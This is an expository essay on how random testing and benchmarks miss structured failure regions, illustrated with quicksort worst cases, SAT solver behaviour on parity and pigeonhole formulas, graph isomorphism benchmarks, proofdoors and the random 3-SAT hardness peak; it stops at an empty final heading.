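# Why random tests and benchmarks miss structured failures in capable systems

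## Inputs, test distributions and failure regions

Testing a computer system means running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. Almost all systems have too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers take a sample. They may draw inputs at random or use a benchmark, a fixed collection of test inputs with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Either way, they treat the resulting score as evidence about the inputs they didn't try.

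Random tests and benchmarks work well enough when failures are scattered among the inputs, but poorly when failures are concentrated in a small family of inputs with a common structure. A system can then pass thousands of tests and still fail on nearly every input in that family. The clearest cases come from programs for hard combinatorial problems. People also judge AI models largely by benchmarks, though it is less settled how far the same lesson applies to them. In both fields, interpreting a good score requires knowing which inputs were not tested.

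### Quicksort on shuffled and sorted lists

Quicksort, which Tony Hoare invented around 1960, is still a standard way to sort a list. The program picks one item, the pivot, and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go to one side and larger ones to the other, which leaves the pivot in its final place. The program then sorts each side the same way. The simplest version always takes the first item as the pivot. Bentley and McIlroy (1993), in *Engineering a Sort Function*, print it in about a dozen lines and label it a toy.

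The cost is the number of comparisons. One pass over n items takes n − 1 of them. If the list is in random order, the pivot is equally likely to be the smallest item, the second smallest and so on, so every split of the remaining items is equally likely too. The average cost C(n) therefore satisfies

C(n) = (n − 1) + (2/n) × [C(0) + C(1) + … + C(n − 1)].

Sedgewick and Wayne solve a recurrence of this kind in *2.3 Quicksort* by multiplying through by n, subtracting the same equation for n − 1, and adding up what remains. Here the result is 2(n + 1)H − 4n, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 items, this is about 11,000 comparisons.

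If the list is already in order, the first item is the smallest, so the first pass puts nothing on one side and 999 items on the other. The next pass leaves 998, and the total is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, about 45 times the average. A lecture trace from Taylor University shows the same pattern with fifteen letters in alphabetical order, which take 105 comparisons. With a million items, the average is about 25 million comparisons, while a sorted list takes about 500 billion.

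Random testing would almost never reveal this. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is sorted. The sort is equally slow whenever each pivot is the smallest or largest item left, but only 2^(n−1) orders, including the sorted one, meet that condition. For ten items that is 512 orders, or about one shuffle in 7,000. For 1,000 items, the number of possible orders has 2,568 digits, and the share that are this slow is so small that no random tester will ever find one. Yet sorted lists are common in practice. One program sorts a file that another has already sorted, or somebody adds a record to the end of an ordered list and sorts the whole list again.

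An *instance* is one concrete input to a problem, such as one list in the sorting example. A *solver* is a program that takes instances of a problem and returns answers, so quicksort is a solver for sorting. *Instance size* is the amount of input, which for a list is the number of items. *Instance structure* is how the parts of an instance are connected, which for a list is the order of the items. The two lists of 1,000 items have the same size, and the factor of 45 comes from their structure alone.

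Theorists usually summarize such numbers in one of two ways. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) defines worst-case analysis as taking the worst performance on any input of a given size, which for the toy quicksort and 1,000 items is 499,500. Average-case analysis takes the mean over some distribution of inputs, and *Average Case Analysis* (Wayne, 2001) uses quicksort on randomly ordered lists as the example. The figure of 11,000 therefore depends on both the program and the assumption of random order, and it does not describe what someone whose lists mostly arrive sorted will see.

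The worst case can mislead in the other direction, by making a method look worse than it is in practice. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems that force it to take time exponential in the number of variables, yet it still solves real problems with millions of variables. Most solvers have bad inputs, which do damage when they come up in real use.

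### Slow answers and wrong answers

A *failure* can be a wrong answer, or no answer within the allowed time. A sorted list makes the toy quicksort slow but never wrong. The comparison function that Bentley and McIlroy give as typical can produce wrong answers. It subtracts one integer from another and checks the sign of the result. On a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around when they overflow, 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 gives −294,967,296, so the sort treats the first number as the smaller. It finishes on time, reports no error and returns a list in the wrong order. This can happen only if the list contains two numbers more than 2,147,483,647 apart. A test that draws its integers between 0 and 999,999, as Bentley and McIlroy did for their timing comparisons, cannot produce such a list.

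A tester needs a clock or counter and a limit to catch slow runs, and an *oracle* to catch wrong answers. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or a trusted reference program. Bentley and McIlroy built a test program that checked for both problems. It counted comparisons, reported any run that used more than about 1.2 n log₂ n, and stopped any run that reached about 10 n log₂ n, which is roughly 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. The toy quicksort exceeds that upper limit on a sorted list. The program also checked every answer against a trusted sort, which exposed several bugs.

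### Test distribution and deployment distribution

The *test distribution* gives the probability that a testing procedure produces each input. The *deployment distribution* gives the probability that each input arrives in real use. A *failure rate* is the probability of failure on an input drawn from a particular distribution, so it is meaningless unless that distribution is stated. The toy quicksort's failure rate is indistinguishable from zero on random shuffles of 1,000 items, but it is 100% for a user who sorts only lists that are already sorted.

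Widely used software has had this problem too. Lee McMahon wrote the Unix sorting routine in the early 1970s, and other versions of Unix copied it. In the summer of 1991 Allan Wilks and Rick Becker, colleagues of Bentley and McIlroy at Bell Labs, noticed that a sort that should have taken minutes had been running for hours. It would have taken weeks to finish. Their data rose from 1 to n and fell back to 1, and on such a list of 2n numbers the routine made about n² comparisons. Its maintainers had not learned of the fault in nearly two decades of daily use. Earlier users may well have hit it and blamed a slow machine, since a slow sort gives no error. Bentley and McIlroy then looked at a dozen Unix libraries and found that they could easily make the sort in every one take quadratic time. *Engineering Radix Sort* (McIlroy, Bostic and McIlroy, 1993) stresses that production quicksorts had failed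 in this way on "perfectly reasonable inputs".

Random tests can also draw from different distributions, which expose different faults. A sorting routine written at Berkeley in 1983 took quadratic time on lists with a few values repeated many times. A tester using random integers from a wide range would have missed the fault because such lists contain few repeats, but random zeros and ones would have exposed it at once. Lists with many repeats are common in deployment because people often sort to bring equal items together, as one of Bentley and McIlroy's users pointed out to them.

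The usual fix for sorted lists is to pick the pivot at random or shuffle the list first. Lecture notes from Stanford University point out that the expected running time, averaged over the program's own random choices, is then low for every input. Randomising deals with order but not with repeated values, and Sedgewick and Wayne warn that many textbook versions, randomised or not, still take quadratic time on lists with many duplicates. Bentley and McIlroy's routine handles both repeated values and organ-pipe lists, but an adversary that reacts to its comparisons can still construct a list that makes it slow.

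### What a failure region is, and what it is not

A *failure region* is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which a given system fails far more often than elsewhere. The region depends on the system. Sorted lists make the toy quicksort perform very badly, but they are the best case for insertion sort, a simple method that slides each item back to its proper place. Insertion sort needs only 999 comparisons for a sorted list of 1,000 items, compared with about 250,000 for the same number of items in random order.

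Software testers use the term a little differently. *VPP-ART* (2021) defines the failure region as the set of all inputs that make a program fail. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines the failure rate as the share of all possible inputs that fail, which assumes that every input is equally likely. Chan and colleagues sorted the patterns of failing inputs into blocks, narrow strips and points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes points as isolated inputs or tiny patches scattered over the whole domain. Several studies found blocks and strips more common than points, which is evidence that failures cluster. Clustered failures should be easier to describe, but these shapes assume inputs that can be plotted, such as pairs of numbers. For lists, formulas and exam questions, the region has to be described by a property in words or symbols, such as "already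 sorted" or "few distinct values".

In a table of results, random error can look like a failure region. Suppose a faulty memory chip spoils one sort in 10,000, whatever the list. Tests on shuffled lists then give a fair estimate of the failure rate on sorted lists, or any other lists, because the fault doesn't depend on the input. If the sorting program has a failure region instead, the estimate holds for the test distribution but may be very wrong for another.

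General difficulty is different from a failure region. Sorting a million items takes more computation than sorting a thousand, whatever the method or the order of the items, and anyone can plan for that by looking at the size. A failure region shows up among inputs of the same size, as when one list of 1,000 items takes 45 times as much computation to sort as another.

People also confuse failure regions with distribution shift, which is a change in the overall distribution of inputs in deployment. If a firm switches from sorting short lists of numbers to sorting long lists of names, its distribution has shifted, and its sorting may slow down on all inputs without any failure region. A failure region can also do harm without a shift. For example, sorted lists may have made up 5% of a program's inputs from the first day, while the testers used shuffled lists. A shift can also make inputs from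 an existing failure region more common.

### SAT and how a modern solver works

Most of the best evidence on structured failures concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Suppose an installer can put packages X, Y and Z on a computer, and let x, y and z mean that it installs them. X needs Y, X also needs Z, Y and Z clash, and the user wants X or Y:

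(not x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (x or y).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause is true. Here only one of the eight possible assignments works, which is to install Y alone. The instance is the formula, its size is its number of variables and clauses, and its structure is how the clauses connect the variables. A "yes" answer is easy to check because the solver can output the assignment, but a "no" answer needs a proof, and the natural oracle is a proof checker.

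Each added variable doubles the number of possible assignments, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Modern solvers instead use conflict-driven clause learning, which *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) outlines. The solver guesses a value for some variable, say x true, and propagates the consequences. The first clause forces y to be true and the second forces z to be true, which makes the third clause false and creates a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back to its cause and adds a new clause, "not x", that permanently rules the cause out. *Dsat* (2026) explains that the original formula already implies any clause learned this way, so adding it loses no solutions, and that the learned clause also determines how many guesses the solver undoes. With x false, the fourth clause forces y to be true, the third forces z to be false, and the formula is solved. On large formulas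 the solver repeats this cycle many times, occasionally restarting but keeping the learned clauses. If no assignment works, it keeps learning clauses until propagation alone produces a contradiction. The running time depends on how much each conflict rules out, which can differ enormously between formulas of equal size.

### The chance that random tests miss a region

Suppose a failure region has weight p under the test distribution, meaning that each test lands in it with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent the probabilities multiply, and n tests all miss it with probability

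(1 − p)^n.

If a failure region has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the test distribution, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If the region has the same probability in deployment and the system receives a million inputs a day, about a hundred of them fall inside it daily. Statisticians can use the same formula to bound the failure rate after a run of tests with no failures, but the bound applies only to the test distribution.

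More testing helps when p is small but not negligible. In this case, 30,000 tests would cut the chance of a miss to about 5%. For the toy quicksort, a random shuffle of the 1,000 items comes out sorted with a probability of one over a number with 2,568 digits. No feasible number of shuffles would bring the chance of a miss noticeably below 100%, but a tester who thinks of trying a sorted list needs only one test.

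## How far structure, rather than size, determines solver performance

Solving times for SAT formulas of equal size differ by far more than the factor of 45 between sorted and shuffled lists, and in a mixed collection of formulas, size is a very poor guide to solving time. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) ran MapleCOMSPS, the winner of the main track of the 2016 SAT competition, on about 7,000 formulas. They tried to predict the logarithm of its running time from the number of variables, the number of clauses and the ratio between them, and scored each prediction by R², the share of the variation it explains.

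Size predicts running time well among formulas with a common origin, which tend to have similar structure, but hardly at all across origins. The R² between size and running time was 0.03 on 1,237 formulas from practical applications such as verification, and 0.04 on 753 formulas that people had crafted to encode mathematical problems. It was 0.84 on 4,968 formulas that all came from SAGE, a software-testing tool.

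That doesn't prove structure accounts for the other 97%. A regression can miss a real relationship if the fitted curve has the wrong shape, and some of the variation comes from luck in the solver's guesses. Stronger evidence comes from very small inputs that solvers can't handle, and from experiments that change an input's size while repeating the same structure.

### Small inputs on which solvers fail

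The organisers of the 2002 SAT competition gave an award to the smallest unsatisfiable formula that no entrant had solved, measuring size by the number of times variables appear in the clauses. Le Berre reports in *Benchmarks* (2002) that the formula, x1_36, has 106 variables and 844 such appearances. The five best solvers ran on it for six hours without an answer. Some formulas with fewer variables also went unsolved.

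The formula encodes parity constraints, each of which requires an odd or an even number of certain variables to be true. A tiny example shows why they are easy for one method and hard for another. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, add modulo 2 so that 1 + 1 = 0, and suppose that

a + b = 1, b + c = 1, a + c = 1.

Adding the three equations gives 0 = 1, because each variable appears twice on the left and cancels, while the right sides add up to 1. No assignment therefore satisfies all three. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, cancels variables in this way systematically and takes only polynomial time.

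A clause-learning solver has to express the same reasoning in clauses. Half of the 2^k combinations of values for k variables violate a parity constraint, and each of these needs its own clause on those variables, because changing any one variable turns a forbidden combination into a permitted one. The constraint therefore takes 2^(k−1) clauses, or 524,288 for 20 variables. As the solver combines short constraints into longer ones, the number of clauses it needs can grow very quickly.

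Soos and Bryant (2023), in *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination*, give recent figures for a related family of parity formulas devised by the logician Alasdair Urquhart. (CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning.) The smallest formula in their benchmark has 153 variables and 408 clauses. Kissat, a leading clause-learning solver, had not finished it after 16 hours, despite 21 more years of faster machines and better clause learning. CryptoMiniSat, which adds a form of Gaussian elimination to clause learning, solved it in one second. It also solved a formula with 33,120 variables from the same family in under five minutes. Solvers of this type are now used to solve formulas like x1_36.

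Kissat's developers could in principle add the same technique, but leading solvers have left it out partly because of a competition rule. Since 2016, the main track has given credit for a "no" answer only if it comes with a proof that a standard checker accepts. Soos and Bryant explain that parity reasoning was hard to turn into such proofs, and they made CryptoMiniSat produce them.

Pigeonhole formulas are another small family with the same effect. They require n + 1 pigeons to fit into n holes with no two in the same hole, which is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses. Eleven clauses give each pigeon a hole, and the other 550 keep each pair of pigeons out of the same hole. Clause-learning solvers in effect build proofs by resolution, a rule that combines two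 clauses into a new one, and every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in n. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) cite such results as successfully explaining why solvers fail on pigeonhole and graph-based parity formulas. Testers can produce these families with *CNFgen* (Lauria, Elffers and colleagues, 2017), a generator that also makes formulas that are easy in theory but extreme in some other way.

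### The same effect in graph isomorphism

The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their vertices. Random graphs are among the easiest instances. A typical solver sorts the vertices into classes by how many neighbours they have, then repeatedly by what kinds of neighbours, until the classes stop splitting. If some classes still hold several vertices, the solver singles out one vertex, continues, and backtracks if necessary. It also looks for symmetries so that it can skip branches that would repeat earlier ones.

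Neuen and Schweitzer (2017), in *Benchmark Graphs for Practical Graph Isomorphism*, constructed graphs on which neither sorting nor symmetry helps much. Their building block contains pairs of vertices that can trade places only if an even number of pairs do so. They connected copies of it at random, so that with high probability no pattern of trades works for the whole graph, and then removed as many vertices as they could. The fastest of five solvers took 19 seconds on one of these "shrunken multipedes" with 720 vertices and 7,447 seconds on one with 1,296. At 1,344 vertices, all five either reached the three-hour time limit or ran out of memory. Four of the five took only 6 to 15 seconds on a different graph with 900,000 vertices.

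The even-number rule is a parity constraint in another form. Dawar and Khan (2018), in *Constructing Hard Examples for Graph Isomorphism*, used this connection to turn random systems of parity equations into graphs. They ran CryptoMiniSat on each system with and without Gaussian elimination, and kept the systems that took much longer to solve without it. The resulting graphs were also hard for isomorphism solvers, which suggests that people can carry a difficult structure from one problem to another.

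### Why hardness also depends on the solver

Parity formulas are hard for Kissat and easy for CryptoMiniSat, so their difficulty depends on the solver as well as the formula. Neuen and Schweitzer's isomorphism results show how far the ranking of solvers can reverse. This table gives times in seconds, and a dash means the solver exceeded three hours or 4 GB of memory.

| Graph | Vertices | bliss | Traces | nauty | saucy | conauto |
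|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken multipede (median of five runs) | 288 | 0.03 | 175 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| X2 | 756 | 656 | 0.04 | 485 | 290 | 0.30 |
| KM7LG | 2,752 | – | 1.4 | – | – | 17 |
| NCKL900K | 900,000 | 10 | 5.9 | 14 | 15 | – |

Traces is about 16,000 times as fast as bliss on X2, but thousands of times slower on the 288-vertex multipede. Traces also timed out on most of Dawar and Khan's larger graphs, usually for lack of memory, while bliss, nauty and conauto did much better. Changing the rule by which bliss picks the next vertex had a large effect on its times. Solver rankings can also differ between experiments. Richie Yeung, who generated some of the graphs for Dawar and Khan, found Traces faster than nauty on his own version of the Neuen and Schweitzer graphs.

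Shrunken multipedes are hard for existing solvers but not hard in principle. Each vertex has at most a fixed number of neighbours, and theorists have known since 1982 how to handle all such graphs in polynomial time. Practical solvers use other methods because those are faster on the graphs people usually have.

None of this makes structure less important than size, but the structure that matters for one solver may be irrelevant to another.

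### A scaling study of hardware-verification formulas

A study from May 2026 examines how much structure matters in formulas that engineers need to solve, rather than in small crafted inputs, which show only that extreme cases exist. Its formulas come from bounded model checking, a way to look for faults in a circuit design. An engineer chooses a number of steps, K, called the depth, and a program writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the circuit can first reach a forbidden state at step K. The formula contains a copy of the circuit's logic for each step, and each copy connects to the next, so raising K makes the formula larger while repeating the same structure.

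Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, took 766 circuits from the benchmark suite of a hardware model-checking competition and generated a family of 100 formulas from each, one for every depth from 1 to 100. They ran the clause-learning solver CaDiCaL on each family at increasing depths until a formula was satisfiable or exceeded the time limit. They then fitted a straight line, a polynomial and an exponential curve to running time as a function of formula size, and labelled each family by the best fit. They gave the straight line a small bonus, because a polynomial can always match a line and may fit better only by fitting noise.

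They also repeated the experiment with a simpler solver that guesses and propagates but doesn't learn clauses.

| Solver | Linear | Polynomial | Exponential | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clause learning | 333 | 268 | 148 | 17 |
| Without clause learning | 169 | 272 | 236 | 89 |

The same tool generated all the families from the same suite, and no obvious surface feature distinguishes the linear ones from the exponential ones. Suppose that two families each take one second at depth 20. If time is proportional to depth in the first and doubles every five steps in the second, then at depth 100 the first takes five seconds and the second takes about 18 hours.

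Size still matters within a family. The difference between the two families would be unnoticeable at depth 20, and in the exponential one a few extra steps can determine whether the solver finishes. The evidence supports only the claim that, for a given solver, structure largely determines how fast running time grows with size. The regressions of Zulkoski and colleagues also fit this claim, since size was a good predictor of running time among formulas from one source but a poor one across sources.

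Switching to the simpler solver on the same formulas cut the number of linear families by almost half, which again shows that the solver matters. The increase in unclassified families probably understates the decline in performance, because a family went unclassified when fewer than five depths finished in time.

Solving time for one family, 6s54, grows exponentially at odd depths and linearly at even ones. An engineer who tested only even depths would conclude that the circuit is easy to check. The odd and even formulas describe the same circuit in the same encoding, and Zhang and colleagues do not yet have a structural explanation for the difference. Their labels also hide such cases, because they replaced each time with the longest time seen up to that depth before fitting a curve, so a family that is slow at only half its depths is labeled by the slow half.

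In another test, they took formulas from linear families and shuffled the order of the clauses and of the variables within each clause, occasionally swapping the roles of true and false. The average solving time rose by 738%. Shuffling preserves a formula's size and the connections between its parts, but it changes the order in which CaDiCaL initially considers the variables. The original order happens to follow the steps of the circuit, so some of the apparent benefit of good structure comes from writing the formula in a helpful order. Not all solvers are this sensitive. When Neuen and Schweitzer renamed the vertices of their graphs at random, only saucy's times changed much.

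Zhang and colleagues switched off clause deletion and the steps that simplify a formula before and during the search to observe clause learning alone, but engineers normally leave these features on. Turning clause deletion back on left the labels of 730 families unchanged, though this doesn't show whether simplification would change them. The labels also come from curve fitting over a limited range, and a family that looks linear up to depth 100 may behave differently at depth 1,000. All the formulas come from hardware verification, so the proportions may not hold for scheduling or cryptography.

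### Earlier measures of structure

Over the past three decades, researchers have proposed many measures to identify the structure that affects solver performance. Most of these measures treat a formula as a graph, with a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that appear in the same clause.

The simplest measure is the *clause-to-variable ratio*, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. It is a good rough guide for random formulas, where running times peak near a particular ratio, although a few formulas in the easy regions are exceptionally hard. In the scaling study, the ratio was nearly the same for linear and exponential families, so it can't explain why they scaled differently.

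*Treewidth* measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which every vertex is joined to every other has the highest possible value. A formula of low treewidth can be solved piece by piece, in time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula. Zhang and colleagues argue that their formulas all have small treewidth, because each copy of the circuit touches only its neighbours. A piece-by-piece method would therefore scale linearly on every family, unlike clause-learning solvers.

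Singh and colleagues reject treewidth for the opposite reason. They list bounded-model-checking formulas among those that are easy despite having large width. Both descriptions may be correct. Adding steps doesn't increase the width, so it stays small relative to a very long formula, but a single copy of a complicated circuit can have a large width. Either way, treewidth doesn't separate the easy formulas from the hard ones.

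A *backdoor* is a set of variables that, once given suitable values, makes the rest of a formula easy to solve. A backdoor is strong if simple propagation can settle the formula whatever values those variables take, and weak if at least one choice of values lets propagation find a solution. In the package-installation formula, x alone is a strong backdoor, because propagation settles the formula whether x is true or false. A small backdoor would explain why a large formula is easy to solve, and researchers have found weak backdoors of around 1% of the variables in many industrial formulas.

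Backdoor size is a poor predictor of solver performance. When Zulkoski and colleagues added information about weak backdoors to the number of variables and clauses, R² on application formulas was only 0.04. They also defined a version of backdoors that accounts for learned clauses and restarts, which is closer to how solvers work. The model using that version reached 0.14. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because many of the computations failed and the models therefore cover different subsets of the formulas. Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoors and rely on this earlier work to rule them out.

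*Community structure* describes how well the variables divide into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual score, modularity, runs from −0.5 to 1. It distinguishes industrial formulas from random ones very well. Zulkoski and colleagues found averages of 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random ones. But a formula can have high modularity and still be extremely hard. Adding Urquhart's 153-variable parity formula, as a separate group, to a large and easy formula with hundreds of groups barely changes the modularity, but a solver like Kissat may then run for days. Theorists have also constructed families of formulas with high modularity that require exponentially long proofs. In the scaling study, modularity was high for both linear and exponential families.

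The shuffling experiment is another reason to doubt that any of these measures is the whole explanation. Shuffling changes none of them, yet solving time rose eightfold.

### Proofdoors

In 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a different kind of measure, which describes how a solver could reason through a formula. The solver would divide an unsatisfiable formula into chunks and work through them in order, carrying forward only a short summary of what the earlier chunks imply. Each summary, called an interpolant, must follow from the previous summary and the current chunk, contradict the remaining chunks, and mention only variables that appear on both sides of the cut. A *proofdoor* is the division into chunks together with the chain of summaries.

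A small parity formula shows how this works. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three variables. One half of the formula requires an odd number of them to be true, and the other half requires an even number, which is impossible. Each half keeps a running total, s in the first and t in the second, and + again means addition modulo 2:

- Chunk 1: s₂ = x₁ + x₂, and t₂ = x₁ + x₂.
- Chunk 2: s₃ = s₂ + x₃, and t₃ = t₂ + x₃.
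- Chunk 3: s₃ is true, and t₃ is false.

Chunk 1 implies that s₂ and t₂ are equal. The first summary states this in two clauses, (not s₂ or t₂) and (s₂ or not t₂). The solver can now discard x₁ and x₂, which never appear again. Chunk 2 adds the same x₃ to two equal totals, so s₃ and t₃ must also be equal, which is the second summary. Chunk 3 contradicts the second summary, which completes the proof. With 1,000 variables instead of three, there would be 999 summaries, each still only two clauses long.

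If the second half adds up the variables in a random order, the formula still has the same number of variables and clauses. Bryant (2022) tested Kissat on formulas of this kind, and it could not solve any with more than 42 variables (124 counting the running totals) within 600 seconds. The difficulty comes from the size of the summaries. Halfway through, s covers 21 of the variables and t covers a random 21. On average, 21 variables are in one total but not the other, so the summary has to relate s and t to the parity of all 21. This parity constraint on 23 variables takes 2^22 clauses, or about four million.

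Splitting the reordered formula in other ways might give shorter summaries. Whether these formulas are hard also depends on the method. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) names Gaussian elimination as one method that has succeeded on parity problems, and proves that a closely related family of formulas has proofs of only about n log n lines if the solver may define new variables.

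For formulas with good proofdoors, Singh and colleagues prove that a short resolution proof exists. Its length is at most proportional to

n × 3^(w+s) × k × c,

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks and c is the largest number of clauses in any summary. The number w measures how far each chunk is from a simple chain, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that any clause in the next one depends on. In the well-ordered parity formula, c and s are 2, w is a constant and k equals the number of variables being added up, so the proof grows no faster than the square of that number. A proofdoor counts as small if k and c grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s at most in proportion to its logarithm. The logarithm matters because 3 raised to a multiple of log n is still only a polynomial in n.

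The size of the summaries can depend heavily on how the formula is divided into chunks. For example, one formula checks whether two multiplication circuits agree that xy = yx for n-bit numbers. Singh and colleagues prove that if a cut separates a whole multiplier from the rest of this formula, the summary at that cut needs at least 2^n clauses, which is more than four billion for 32-bit numbers. Yet the same formula has a small proofdoor if the chunks avoid such cuts. Their theorem about solvers also assumes a solver that always makes the best possible guesses, so a small proofdoor means that a short proof exists, but not that a real solver will find it.

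Zhang and colleagues tested whether CaDiCaL does so on the hardware formulas, with one chunk for each step of the circuit. They computed summaries with separate tools and checked whether the solver learned clauses that served the same function as each summary, in the right order. For summaries from the interpolation program iZ3, the check finished on 133 linear families and 18 exponential ones. The solver followed the whole chain in order in 102 of the linear families (77%) and seven of the exponential ones (39%).

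The comparison is suggestive, but the sample is small, since only 18 of the 148 families the study labelled exponential gave a result. For the logically strongest summaries, the check finished on 48 linear families and only four exponential ones. The solver followed the chain in 41 of the linear families and three of the exponential ones, which shows no clear difference. The size of the summaries is better evidence. It usually stayed below a fixed limit in linear families and grew exponentially in most of the exponential families that the researchers could measure. In 6s54, both the proofdoors and the solving times grew quickly at odd depths and slowly at even ones.

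The shuffled formulas fit the theory less neatly. After shuffling, the researchers could compute proofdoors at three or more depths for 184 of the linear families. Proofdoor size still grew linearly in 27.7% of these families, but it grew exponentially in another 27.7% and fitted neither curve well in the rest. Shuffling can't destroy a proofdoor, because the same chunks and summaries exist whatever the order of the clauses, so the larger proofdoors are only the ones the tool found in the shuffled version. This supports the idea that a poor order prevents programs from finding the short proof. It also means that the existence of a small proofdoor isn't enough to predict a short running time.

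### Explaining a failure and predicting it

Testers can't at present use proofdoors to identify difficult inputs before running the solver, which is where a measure of structure would be most useful to them. Deciding whether a given division into chunks has a proofdoor within given limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. In practice the calculations often timed out, especially on the exponential families, where a warning would be most valuable. Zhang and colleagues respond that large proofdoors plausibly cause both the slow solving and the slow calculation, so the timeouts don't count against the theory. That is a fair defence of proofdoors as an explanation, but it doesn't make them usable for prediction.

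Older measures have the same problem. Zulkoski and colleagues allowed 24 hours to search a formula for a weak backdoor, compared with 5,000 seconds for the solver to solve it, and obtained a value for only 306 of 1,238 application formulas. Weak backdoors exist only in satisfiable formulas, so a tester would need to know whether a formula is satisfiable before deciding whether to look for one.

Researchers who mainly want predictions build *empirical hardness models*, statistical models that estimate a solver's running time from measurable features of an instance. Some use many features that are quick to compute, without requiring any theory of why they matter. Instance space analysis uses the same kind of feature to map which inputs a benchmark contains. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) built one of the more successful models in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*.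 They divided each formula into communities, divided those into smaller communities, and so on until no further division improved the score. Features of the resulting hierarchy predicted the running time of the solver MapleSAT with an R² of 0.83.

That is far above the 0.03 that size alone achieved on application formulas, but the two figures come from different collections. Li and colleagues used 10,869 formulas from five classes, including verification, cryptography and random formulas. Their features could also be used to identify a formula's class with about 99% accuracy. If the classes differ in typical difficulty, a model can score well partly by recognising the class, even if it cannot distinguish easy verification formulas from hard ones. Zhang and colleagues write that hierarchical community structure fails to separate their linear and exponential families, although the result they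 describe in detail concerns ordinary modularity.

For a new circuit, an engineer can therefore learn more from running the solver at a series of small depths than from any of these measures. Those runs take little compute and show how quickly solving time grows with depth. They should include both odd and even depths.

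## Why random sampling rarely produces the failing inputs

An engineer checking a circuit can generate formulas that share its structure. Testers without a circuit or similar problem to work from have often drawn formulas at random, which takes little effort and doesn't favour any particular solver. But random formulas can come from many different distributions, and a poor choice once made SAT look much easier than it is.

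### Early results that made SAT look easy

In the 1980s theorists proved that simple procedures solve certain kinds of random formula in polynomial time on average. Purdom and Brown published one such proof in 1985. A common way to generate the formulas was the constant-probability model, in which each clause includes each of the 2N literals (the N variables and their negations) independently with a fixed probability p.

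Gent and Walsh (1994) point out in *Easy problems are sometimes hard* that these formulas are easy partly because some clauses are empty, and an empty clause can't be true. With 100 variables and p = 0.015, a clause has three literals on average, but about 5% of clauses have none. More than 99% of formulas with 100 clauses therefore contain at least one empty clause, and a solver can show that these are unsatisfiable without any search. Raising p enough to avoid empty clauses often makes the formulas very easy to satisfy instead.

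Random tests can also make graph colouring look easier than it is. The problem is to decide whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share one. In the worst case it is as hard as SAT, but *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) notes that it takes only linear time on average over uniformly random graphs. If each pair of vertices is joined with probability 1/2, any four vertices are all joined to each other with probability 1/64, and four such vertices need four colours. A program that checks separate groups of four will find such a group after about 64 tries on average, however large the graph is, so it can nearly always answer "no" quickly.

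*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that random formulas can be hard if they come from the right distribution. In *random 3-SAT*, every clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2, so no clause can be empty or very long. For a given number of variables, the tester chooses only the number of clauses.

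### The peak near 4.27 clauses per variable

A three-variable clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its variables, so any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With N variables and L clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2^N × (7/8)^L.

A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 200 clauses has about 3 × 10^18 solutions on average. With 600 clauses, the average is about 0.00002, so at most about one formula in 49,000 has any solution. The average falls to 1 at log 2 / log(8/7), or about 5.19, clauses per variable.

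In experiments, random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a lower ratio, about 4.27. Between the two ratios, most formulas have no solutions, but a few have so many that the average stays above 1.

Typical solving times peak near the same ratio. With few clauses, solutions are plentiful and the solver usually finds one by guessing. With many, it reaches a contradiction after a few guesses and can rule out large numbers of assignments at once. Near a ratio of 4.27, solutions are rare or absent, but contradictions appear only after many guesses.

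*Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (Larrabee and Tsuji, 1992) found the peak in solving time with several algorithms, using 500 formulas at each ratio. On formulas with 170 variables, one solver took less than 10 seconds on average at ratios far from the peak and almost 45 minutes at the peak. Because the peak occurs at roughly the same ratio whatever the algorithm, formulas from this region became a standard test for SAT solvers, and researchers now use them to test language models too.

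Larrabee and Tsuji doubted that random formulas represent practical ones. They had four formulas from circuit testing, each with about 2,500 variables and 8,000 clauses. Their solver finished two in about a minute but had not finished the other two after a weekend. A random 3-SAT formula with the same ratio of clauses to variables, about 3.2, would be on the easy side of the difficulty peak, although the comparison is loose because about half the clauses in the circuit formulas had only two literals.

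### A very hard formula among easy ones

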